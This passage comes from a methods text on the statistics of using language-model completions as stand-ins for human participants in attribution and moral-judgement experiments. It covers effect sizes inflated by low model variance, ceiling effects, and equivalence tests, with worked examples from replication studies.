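| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.19 |
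| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.13 |

Collecting ten times as many completions of the same five items reduces the standard error by 0.01, while spreading the original 1,000 completions over 50 items cuts it by more than half. The sampling term in the formula depends only on QK, the total number of completions per condition, so spreading them over more items leaves that term unchanged and reduces the other term.

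The 15 self-rating gaps have a variance of 1.21. Judging from their published standard errors, about 0.05 of this comes from sampling and the remaining 1.16 is real variation between questions and models. The table shows how the standard error of 0.284 would change with a different number of completions.

| Completions per question, model and condition | Standard error of the self-rating gap |
|---|---|
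| 1 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.284 |
| Unlimited | 0.278 |

With one completion per question, sampling would account for most of the variance. This agrees with Wang's comparisons of models. When Wang compared two versions of a model that had started from the same point, the choice of questions on one coding test contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as sampling did. Ten completions remove most of the sampling noise from the self-ratings, and the next 90 remove little more. For a claim about these three models, asking 50 questions with ten completions each would have used the same 3,000 completions and reduced the standard error from 0.28 to about 0.11, assuming the new questions varied as much as the old ones.

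Kim and colleagues could have created more items about technology, nature and animals with almost no new wording. Each category has five things and five mental capacities, but the questionnaire pairs each thing with only one capacity. The models rate a cheetah's emotions, a cow's intentions and a fish's free will, but never a fish's emotions. If the cheetah question shows a larger effect than the fish question, the difference could be due to either the animal or the capacity. Combining every thing with every capacity would give 25 questions per category, which at 20 completions each would require as many completions as five questions at 100 each. These 25 questions would provide less information than 25 unrelated ones, because they reuse the same five things and five capacities, but they would make it possible to separate the effect of the thing from that of the capacity.

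When new items do take work, the square-root rule from the previous section carries over to gaps. If an item costs as much as c completions, the best number per item and condition is

K = (σ/τ) · √c

For σ = 2, τ = 1 and c = 100, K is 20.

Researchers who test models on existing benchmarks face the same choice between more items and more repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance on a test of general knowledge, so its procedure allocates the budget to items first. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) developed a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, the method gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform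 random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

The bootstrap that resamples whole items also needs enough items. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses it on 100 prompts with 100 completions each, where it works well. With five items, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different sets, and its standard errors are about 11% too small on average, so a t-test on the five gaps is better.

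## Published psychology experiments repeated on models: which spread to divide by

Psychologists usually report the difference between two mean ratings as Cohen's d, which divides that difference by the standard deviation of the ratings. In human studies, the standard deviation reflects how much people differ. Repeated completions from one model may hardly differ at all, in which case d can be far larger than any value found in people.

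In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict which published findings hold up when the experiment is repeated by other researchers. They used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published experiments on people. Nine of the 14 findings replicated, meaning the project found a significant effect in the original direction. One of the nine, first reported by Joshua Knobe in 2003, concerns attributions of intent. People are more likely to call a side effect of a company executive's decision intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful.

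Saynova and colleagues put the questions to GPT-4o and three small open models. They collected 1,000 completions per condition at each of several temperatures, with each answer a letter standing for a point on the scale. A significant effect in the original direction amounted to a prediction that the finding would replicate. They excluded studies with too many unusable replies.

The score is F1, which combines precision p (the share of predicted successes that did replicate) and recall r (the share of actual successes that the model predicted):

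F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

The number of studies behind each score is in brackets.

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 (13) | 0.67 (12) | 0.77 (11) | 0.80 (5) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.22 (12) | 0.50 (12) | 0.67 (11) | 0.60 (10) |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 (11) | 0.67 (10) | 0.36 (10) | – |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.46 (13) | 0.50 (13) | 0.55 (11) | 0.80 (5) |

The headline results are each model's best score at temperatures up to 1.0: 77% for Mistral, 67% for Llama and GPT-4o, and 55% for Qwen. The two scores of 80% at a temperature of 1.5 come from only five studies each.

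F1 doesn't count correct predictions that a finding will fail to replicate, so a rule that uses no information can score well. Predicting that all 14 findings will replicate gives a precision of 9/14 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.78. Seven of the 11 studies behind Mistral's F1 of 0.77 replicated, so the same rule scores 0.78 on those too. Mistral's accuracy is slightly higher, with eight correct predictions against the rule's seven. Its precision is more encouraging, since five of the six findings it marked as replicable did replicate.

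These predictions also depend on the number of completions. With 1,000 per condition, a d as small as about 0.09 is significant. Two of Mistral's six positive predictions come from d values of 0.10 and 0.11, which would not have been significant with 500 completions per condition.

### Effect sizes above 20

The values of d for Knobe's experiment vary enormously between models and temperatures:

| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 |
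|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.12 | 21.55 | 10.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.36 | 4.38 | 3.04 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.23 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 0.33 | 0.70 |

(The published table lists Qwen's 4.23 as a second result at T = 0.5, apparently by mistake.)

Across all the studies, Saynova and colleagues counted 12 effects larger than 4 at the two lowest temperatures. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeds 2.0. Saynova and colleagues conclude that the low variance at low temperatures biases d upwards. When all the completions were identical, they could not calculate d and counted the case as a failed replication.

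Suppose a model answers 2 in one condition and 6 in the other, except that a small share of completions, the same in both conditions, are one point higher. The gap between the means is always 4 points, but d is 14.7 if that share is 8%, 20.4 if it is 4%, and 40.2 if it is 1%. The difference between a d of 15 and a d of 20 therefore reflects a few stray answers and is almost no evidence of how strongly the model distinguishes harm from help.

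Changes in spread can't explain a change in the sign of d, which happens only if the means change order. In another of the studies, people thought a teacher was more likely to call on students who had not prepared for class. Llama's d for this study was −4.42 at T = 0.1, −0.21 at T = 0.5, 0.17 at T = 1.0 and 0.24 at T = 1.5. All four values were highly significant, so a researcher who ran only one temperature could have confidently reported an effect in either direction. As the section on temperature showed, such a reversal is possible when a model uses three or more different ratings.

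### Dividing by the model's spread or by people's

For two conditions with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ ratings, Cohen's d is

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s_p

where s_p is the pooled standard deviation:

s_p = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

In small samples d is slightly too large on average. Multiplying it by a correction factor gives Hedges' g:

g = d · (1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9))

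According to *Brain‐wide inferiority and equivalence tests in fMRI group analyses*, the correction matters most with fewer than 20 observations per group. It multiplies d by 0.96 with ten completions per condition and by 0.9996 with a thousand, so a d of 21 barely changes in either case.

Suppose that each completion rates ten statements about how much someone is to blame, and a researcher averages the ten ratings into one score. The mean scores in two conditions differ by 0.3 points. Across completions the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and across people who filled in the same questionnaire they have one of 1.2. The researcher can then calculate

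0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5  or  0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25

The 1.5 measures how well a single completion's score distinguishes the two conditions. If the scores are normally distributed, a random completion from the higher condition scores above one from the lower condition 86% of the time. The 0.25 compares the model's gap with the differences between people. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 0.25 doesn't imply that people would show the same gap in the experiment.

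(If each completion gave only one whole-number rating, d could not reach 1.5 here. A mean that lies between two whole numbers requires some spread, and for a gap of 0.3 the pooled standard deviation is at least 0.32.)

Both numbers are correct, but they are for planning different studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point gap, a researcher needs about eight or nine completions per condition from the model, but would need about 250 participants per condition if people showed the same gap. Someone who planned the human study from the model's d of 1.5 would recruit eight or nine people per condition and have less than a 10% chance of finding the effect.

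The usual labels for effect sizes cause a similar problem. By Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and above 0.8 is large. Cohen meant these as rough guides for behavioural research, where the standard deviation usually measures how much people differ. Even there they don't suit every field, and *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* lists revised versions for sport science and for resistance training.

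The standard deviation of one model's completions depends on settings that the researcher or provider chose. Lowering the temperature alone can turn a small effect size into a large one, as in an earlier example.

### Other ways to report the same gap

Suppose 100 completions and 100 people per condition rate blame from 1 to 5. The table shows how many gave each rating.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
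|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, condition A | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| Model, condition B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| People, condition A | 15 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 3.00 | 1.27 |
| People, condition B | 8 | 14 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 3.50 | 1.25 |

The mean rises by half a point in both groups. Here is the same rise on five measures:

| Measure | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
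| Gap in scale points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap divided by the human standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's d, from each group's own spread | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| Cliff's delta | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Shift in an ordinal model | about 1.3 | about 0.4 |

The gap in scale points is the easiest to understand, especially when reported with the standard deviations of both conditions. Readers can then calculate d or divide by some other standard deviation. But half a point means little to someone who doesn't know the scale, and results from a 5-point and an 11-point scale are hard to compare.

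Dividing by the human standard deviation gives a unit that doesn't depend on the model's temperature. *PROTOCOL*, the plan for a review of research on public services in poorer countries, similarly uses the control group's standard deviation alone when a programme is likely to change the spread. But the researcher needs human ratings of the same item in the same wording, and the result depends on who gave them. A group of students who mostly agree would make the model's gap look larger than a national sample would.

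Cliff's delta compares every rating in one condition with every rating in the other:

δ = (pairs in which B is higher − pairs in which B is lower) / all pairs

The model's ratings form 10,000 pairs. The condition B rating is higher in 5,000, lower in 500 and equal in the rest, so δ is 0.45. This measure uses only the order of the ratings, which suits Likert scales, and *Development and testing of the Sleep Health And Wellness Questionnaire (SHAWQ)* uses it for its ordinal data. But δ still depends on the model's spread. If a model always answers 3 in condition A and 4 in condition B, δ is 1, its maximum, and it is also 1 if the model always answers 1 and 5.

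An ordinal model treats each rating as the visible result of a judgement on a continuous, hidden scale. Thresholds τ divide that scale into the five ratings, and they can be any distance apart. With c = 0 for condition A and c = 1 for condition B,

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ_k − β · c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β is how far the hidden judgements shift between conditions. The method fixes the standard deviation of the hidden judgements at 1, so β is once again a gap in units of the model's own spread. That is why the shift is about three times as large for the model as for people.

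Anyone comparing a model with people should therefore start with the difference in scale points and both standard deviations. Cliff's delta or an ordinal model can then show whether the result depends on treating the scale points as equally spaced, but neither makes a model's completions comparable with a group of people.

### Larger effects and fewer distinct ratings

Experiments designed for people often produce effects that look too large when they are repeated on models. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) first repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76.0% of the main effects in both direction and significance, but only 47.0% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The confidence intervals from GPT-4's answers contained the original effect size in 19.44% of cases, and most of the model's effects were above the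 upper limit of the original confidence interval.

The final study covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, and all three produced larger effects than the original experiments. The models also showed a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

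Li, one of the study's authors, suggests that human minds are noisy and distracted, whereas repeated calls go to essentially the same model. This would make differences between conditions larger and differences within them smaller. If only the spread within conditions shrinks, the gap between conditions is the same number of scale points for the model as for people, and the larger d is misleading. If the gap itself grows, the scenario affects the model's ratings more than people's. A standardized effect size can't distinguish these cases, so a replication study should also report means and standard deviations.

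Some models gave identical answers across runs, so Cui and colleagues added instructions that simulated a more diverse population. The size of d must therefore have depended partly on how much spread these instructions added to the answers.

Some of the extra significant results may also be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating a single human study as the truth, since many have low statistical power. But missed effects are unlikely to explain most of a rate this high, and with enough completions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

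Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes a study led by Matthew Grizzard that compared models with people on average moral ratings instead of effects. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and the study compared these predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The predictions were highly correlated with people's ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models predicted better ratings than people gave for good and neutral actions, and worse ratings for bad ones.

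One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. An average over many people can take almost any value, so some of this difference may come from rounding. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

Suppose, for example, that the human means for six situations are 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 5.6, 6.2 and 6.8, and a model rates the first three 1 and the last three 7. The correlation is 0.98, because the model separates bad actions from good ones. But an experiment comparing the first situation with the third would find a difference of 1.2 points in people and none in the model. A high correlation across very different situations is therefore poor evidence that a model will detect the finer differences that most attribution experiments study.

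### Forecasting people's answers and replacing people

Models can still forecast average effects well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as that of human forecasters' predictions. Hullman and colleagues put the corresponding correlation in Cui and colleagues' study at roughly 0.5, and note that the models overestimated effect sizes in both studies.

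The two results are compatible because exaggerating every effect by the same factor doesn't change the correlation. If a model's effects were always three times as large as people's, the correlation would be 1. A researcher who wants to choose the most promising of ten scenarios could use such a model as it is, since only the order matters. To predict the size of the effect in people, the researcher would first have to estimate the exaggeration from experiments with known human results.

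A model can also forecast results directly instead of playing the participants. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions with the actual effect sizes. The correlation was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. With direct forecasts, researchers don't have to interpret the spread of completions, because the model predicts the effect itself.

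Good forecasts may partly reflect memory, since many published experiments are in the models' training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, of which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested predictions on new scenarios.

A more basic objection is also that completions are not participants. People differ in their values, experience and attention, so some judge more leniently than others, but a thousand completions of one fixed prompt contain no such differences between individuals. Saynova and colleagues accept this point. They assume only that the associations models have learned may be similar enough to human ones to help choose which studies to repeat with people, not that models reproduce the human distribution of answers.

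Researchers can add variety by describing a different person in each prompt, or by building a "digital twin" from one person's earlier answers. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations, built from interviews with 1,000 people, that reproduced those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a more recent study, which found that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they model.

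Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models' answers differed notably from people's when a small change in a scenario's wording greatly changed its meaning. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. They conclude that researchers need to check a model against human answers for every new application. The mismatch with people's answers is a serious problem for attribution studies, because their conditions often differ by only a word or two, as "harm" and "help" do in Knobe's story.

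Even small errors in a model's ratings can make the gap between conditions wrong. If the model rates blame 0.2 points too high in one condition and 0.2 too low in the other, its average error is zero but the gap is wrong by 0.4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

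Their preferred remedy for studies of people is statistical calibration, which combines many simulated answers with a smaller human sample. A simplified version for a gap between conditions is

calibrated gap = model's gap on all items + (human gap − model's gap) on the shared items

Suppose a model rates 500 pairs of stories, with an average gap of 0.8 points. On a random 50 of these pairs, the average gap is 0.3 points for people and 0.7 for the model. The calibrated gap is 0.8 + (0.3 − 0.7), or 0.4 points. The calculation stays in scale points, so it doesn't use the spread of the model's completions in place of human spread.

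Simulated answers help more when they closely follow the human ones. If the model's errors vary widely from story to story, the correction will be uncertain and the result may be hardly more precise than the human sample alone. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using model outputs as data, therefore describes simulated participants as a way to amplify a human sample instead of fully replacing it.

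## Motives of a whistleblower: ratings at the top of the scale

Reporting a mean gap in scale points avoids dividing by a spread that depends on the temperature. But no rating can go past the end of the scale, so a gap can shrink or disappear when a model already gives one condition the highest rating. The Dr Bauer study by Wu and Dreher has many ratings at the top of the scale.

In the story, Dr Bauer learns of a colleague's false billing. There are four endings: Dr Bauer stays silent, or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The rater scores 28 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). Twelve concern motives, with three statements each for duty, a wish to help, self-interest and a wish to harm. The other 16 concern character, such as whether Dr Bauer is honest.

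The human ratings come from an earlier German study with two samples. In the first-hand version, 125 people read about a recent event in their own team. In the second-hand version, 742 people read that they had heard about the event some time after it happened.

Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered the same questions at a temperature of 0.8. Wu and Dreher collected 200 valid replies per model for each ending and version. Each prompt described an imaginary respondent from Germany of a given age and gender, who was sometimes a student. The mix of these personas roughly matched the human sample. The order of the statements and the genders of the two doctors also varied, so the 200 replies are single completions of slightly different prompts rather than repeated completions of one prompt.

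The personas made little difference. A 15.7-year change in age, the difference in mean age between the two human samples, moved the models' motive ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. Other personal details can matter more. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. Changing the job role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, and changing the gender by 0.06.

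Models can also respond too weakly to a detail that should settle the answer. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026), some personas had not used the internet for a month. Only 17% of their answers to questions about PCs were in the lowest category, compared with 78% of answers from real people who reported the same.

The table shows how mean ratings changed from silence to disclosure, averaged over the three kinds of disclosure, in the first-hand version.

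| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 |
| Wish to help | −0.01 | +0.65 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | +0.26 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 |
| Character | +1.23 | +0.62 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 |

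Every model's gaps for character and duty were in the same direction as people's. But the models also took disclosure as a sign that Dr Bauer wanted to help others, which people on average did not. People suspected a wish to harm mostly in the newspaper ending, which they rated 3.68, compared with 2.06 for silence. The models' mean ratings for the newspaper ending ranged from 1.32 to 2.63.

### A correlation of 0.92 from four means

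Researchers often summarize the agreement between a model and people by correlating their condition means. For Llama's character ratings in the first-hand version, this correlation is 0.92:

| | Silence | Compliance department | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.70 | 4.34 | 4.05 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.09 | 5.08 | 4.98 | 4.08 |

People rated Dr Bauer's character 0.68 points higher for going to the newspaper than for staying silent. Llama's difference was −0.01 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.15). The correlation is still high because people and Llama both gave their two highest mean ratings for reporting to the compliance department and to the authorities. The correlation is also unaffected by differences in overall level, and Llama rated the silent Dr Bauer 1.4 points higher than people did.

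The lack of a gap in Llama's ratings is not robust. In the second-hand version, which has a different introduction and older personas, Llama rated silence 4.04 and the newspaper 4.56.

Another measure of similarity, Tucker's congruence coefficient, was even less informative. Across all 20 condition means, the models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 in the first-hand version. A rater who gave every condition a mean of 3.5 would have scored 0.964. Wu and Dreher therefore left this measure out of their main analysis.

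### What a ceiling does to a gap

A ceiling effect occurs when so many ratings are at the highest point that the scale can no longer register an increase. A floor effect is the same problem at the lowest point. *Robustness of statistical methods* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes a dispute about a ceiling effect. In 2008 the psychologist Simone Schnall reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after reading words related to cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and Schnall argued that too many of its participants had given the maximum rating. Several researchers reanalysed the data but disagreed on how to measure the effect of the ceiling.

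In Wu and Dreher's data, the share of replies that gave a 6 to all three duty statements ranged from 45% to 71% across models. These shares include the silence condition, where such ratings are rarer. Gemini's mean duty rating for silence was 1.01, so the replies that make up its 71% must all come from the other three endings, where they are about 95% of the total.

The ceiling complicates the comparison of duty gaps, which range from 0.62 points for Llama to 4.95 for Gemini. All five models have similar means after disclosure, between 5.50 and 5.97, so the gaps differ mainly because the models rated silence differently. Llama rated silence 4.88 on average, so its gap could not have exceeded 1.12 points, while Gemini's could have reached 4.99.

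Differences between kinds of disclosure may also disappear. In the first-hand version, people rated duty 0.59 points higher when Dr Bauer told the compliance department rather than the authorities. For the models, this difference was never more than 0.04 points. This may be because the models' ratings didn't depend on who was told, or because they were already at the top of the scale.

An example shows how a ceiling affects the usual statistics. Suppose that, on a scale without an upper limit, a model's ratings would equal their mean half the time and be one point lower or one point higher a quarter of the time each, and that condition B's mean would always be one point above condition A's. On the actual scale, every rating above 6 becomes a 6. The last column is the t-statistic, the gap divided by its standard error, for 200 ratings per condition.

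| Means without a limit | Recorded means | Gap | Standard deviations | Cohen's d | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 4.00 and 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.00 and 5.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 and 0.43 | 1.28 | 12.8 |
| 6 and 7 | 5.75 and 6.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 and 0 | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| 7 and 8 | 6.00 and 6.00 | 0 | 0 and 0 | undefined | undefined |

Cohen's d falls more slowly than the gap because the ceiling also reduces the spread. In the third row, the gap has shrunk by three quarters, but d is still large by Cohen's convention and the t-test is highly significant.

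When the condition means are far apart, the loss of spread can instead make d very large, as it did when models repeated Knobe's experiment. Gemini's duty ratings averaged 1.01 for silence and were all 6 for the compliance department. With 200 replies per condition, these figures imply a d above 30. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, also reports values above 30 and warns against reading them as conventional effect sizes.

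A ceiling can even create a gap between two sets of scores with the same true mean, if their spreads differ. It cuts off more of the distribution with the wider spread, which lowers that distribution's recorded mean. Wang and Li (2025) simulated such paired scores in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*. When the wider spread was 1.5 times the narrower one and 10% of the less variable scores reached the ceiling, 18.2% of t-tests with 100 pairs gave a false positive, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 pairs, 63.3% did. Collecting more completions would therefore make this kind of false gap more likely to be statistically significant.

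When the spreads were equal, false positives stayed near 5%, but the tests underestimated real gaps. With 100 pairs and a medium-sized true effect, the estimate was about 15% too small when a tenth of the first scores were at the ceiling, and 39% too small when three tenths were.

Wang and Li recommend a Tobit model, which treats a maximum score as "this high or higher" and estimates the mean the scores would have had without a limit. The model removed almost all the bias in their simulations, where the true scores followed the normal distribution it assumes.

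It is less clear that a language model has a true score above 6, because its rating of 6 is just a token drawn from the rating distribution. Gemini's mean rating was 6.00, and a claim about the ratings needs no correction. The ceiling becomes a problem when a researcher concludes that Gemini attributes equal duty to a doctor who tells the compliance department and one who tells the authorities. Šimkovic and Träuble found that tests based on the order of ratings generally worked best for discrete data, but no test can separate two conditions in which every rating is a 6.

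### Regression coefficients and smaller samples

Wu and Dreher also used regression to measure how each motive relates to character. When people's rating of the wish to harm was one point higher, their character rating was 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, with the ending and the other motives held constant. The relation was weaker in most models, with coefficients from −0.07 to +0.01. Every model differed significantly from people except Gemini (p = .051).

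A ceiling can raise or lower such a coefficient. Suppose that, without a limit, four replies would have duty ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8 and character ratings of 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The character rating then rises by 0.5 for each point of duty. On a scale that ends at 6, the duty ratings become 5, 6, 6 and 6. The average character rating is 3 where duty is 5 and 4 where duty is 6, so the coefficient doubles to 1.0.

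A ceiling on the outcome has the opposite effect. If duty is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and character would be 5, 6, 7 and 8, the true coefficient is 1. With a ceiling of 6, character is recorded as 5, 6, 6 and 6, and the coefficient falls to 0.3. The models' ratings of the wish to harm are mostly near the floor, which by itself would tend to make the coefficient steeper, as in the earlier duty example. The floor therefore doesn't obviously explain why the relation was weaker in the models, although the direction of its effect is hard to predict with four related motives in one regression.

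Gemini's duty ratings were all identical within each of two of the four endings, so those two endings provide no information about how duty relates to character. When Wu and Dreher excluded them, Gemini's difference from people became significant for duty (p = .015), and the p-value for the wish to harm rose from .051 to .714. They therefore treat Gemini's coefficients with caution.

Wu and Dreher also checked whether the larger model samples could have made small differences significant, as each model had given 1,600 replies, compared with 867 from people. They randomly reduced each model's replies to the human numbers 300 times and repeated the test for the wish to harm. The difference remained significant in at least 99% of draws for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, 75% for Llama and 59% for GPT-4o, where it was only just significant in a typical draw.

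These percentages don't give the chance that a new study would find the same result, because the draws all used the same story and shared most of their data. Each draw kept about 93% of the second-hand replies and 16% of the first-hand ones. Gemini's result is puzzling because the supplement lists its difference as significant in all 300 draws, although the p-value with all the data was .051. The change in the balance between the two versions might explain this, but the loss of data alone would not.

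### Two hundred identical ratings

In each condition, at least 195 of Gemini's 200 replies differed from one another somewhere in the 28 ratings. But every reply about the compliance department or the authorities had a 6 for all three duty statements, so the variance and the usual standard error of those ratings are zero. As with Gemma 2 9B's identical answers about God, a standard error of zero does not prove certainty.

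*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval for proportions instead. If a share p̂ of n replies has some property, *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the limits of the Wilson interval as

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When all the replies have the property, p̂ is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 200 replies this is 200/203.84, or 98.1%.

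So up to 1.9% of Gemini's replies in such a condition could include a lower duty rating. If every duty rating in those replies were 1, the true mean would be 5.91.

### Counts for each scale point, and other scales

Very different sets of ratings can have the same mean near the end of the scale. In 200 ratings, a mean of 5.90 could come from 180 sixes and 20 fives, or from 196 sixes and 4 ones. A table with the number of ratings at each point for each condition shows the distribution and lets readers calculate any other statistic. A study without room for this table can follow *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which examines the shares of ratings at the floor and ceiling and how much of the scale each model used in each condition.

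Wu and Dreher report one ceiling share per model, for duty only and across all endings. They report none for people, whose duty ratings averaged 5.62 when Dr Bauer told the compliance department. At least 62% of those ratings must have been 6. Without the human shares, it is hard to judge how much of the compression is specific to models.

Other data do show that models use less of the scale than people do. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79 for models and 1.19 for people.

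Cronbach's alpha, a common check on questionnaires, can stay high even when ratings cluster at the top of the scale. It measures how closely a questionnaire's items vary together, and values near 1 indicate close agreement. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development*, alpha stayed near .94 although the models hardly used the lowest category. Alpha depends on the ratio of the item variances to the variance of the total score, and both had shrunk in similar proportion. For GPT-4o's ratings of the three duty statements in Wu and Dreher's study, alpha rounds to 1.00, so the second and third statements added almost no information.

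A longer scale might leave more room at the top, but a model may just choose the new maximum. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models rated their own confidence from 1 to 10, and 37.3% of the ratings were 10. New labels may help more. If 6 meant "this was Dr Bauer's only motive" instead of "strongly agree", a rater would have a reason to give it less often. But in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development*, reversing the order of the categories did not bring back the missing low ratings.

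Changing the scale also changes the ratings. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in the number of points, whether they included negative numbers, and whether they allowed decimals. Changing one of these features moved a score by about a tenth of the scale's range on average, or half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different category, such as from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". A researcher who tries a finer scale should therefore use it for every condition being compared.

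*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that direct numerical answers from models tend to be too narrowly distributed, so researchers can also collect free-text answers and convert them to numbers afterwards.

### Testing whether a gap is small enough to ignore

Finally, Wu and Dreher compared the two versions of the story. People in the second-hand sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than those in the first-hand sample (95% interval 0.13 to 0.55 lower). The samples also differed in age and recruitment, so the wording may not be the cause. The models' ratings differed between versions by −0.06 to +0.07 points.

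A non-significant test would not show that the models' difference is negligible, because a study with few or noisy ratings can miss a large one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to test for a negligible gap directly. The researcher first fixes the smallest gap that would matter, which Wu and Dreher set at 0.20 points. The procedure then tests whether the data rule out gaps of that size or larger in either direction:

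t_lower = (gap + 0.20) / standard error

t_upper = (gap − 0.20) / standard error

For Llama's duty ratings in replies with matching personas, the second-hand mean is 0.06 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.056. The first test statistic is 0.26/0.056, or 4.6, which rules out a true gap of −0.20 or below (p < .001). The second is −0.14/0.056, or −2.5, which rules out a true gap of +0.20 or above (p = .006). Both tests must be significant, so the p-value to report is the larger one, .006. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −0.20 and +0.20. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

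An ordinary test instead checks whether the 95% interval excludes zero. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes. The first three rows below use approximate intervals based on Wu and Dreher's results, and the last shows what would happen to Llama's duty ratings with a tenth as many replies.

| Ratings | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval | Different from zero? | Within ±0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
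| Llama, duty | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.15 | Not shown | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3, duty | −0.087 | −0.170 to −0.004 | −0.16 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama, wish to harm | −0.23 | −0.34 to −0.12 | −0.32 to −0.14 | Yes | Not shown |
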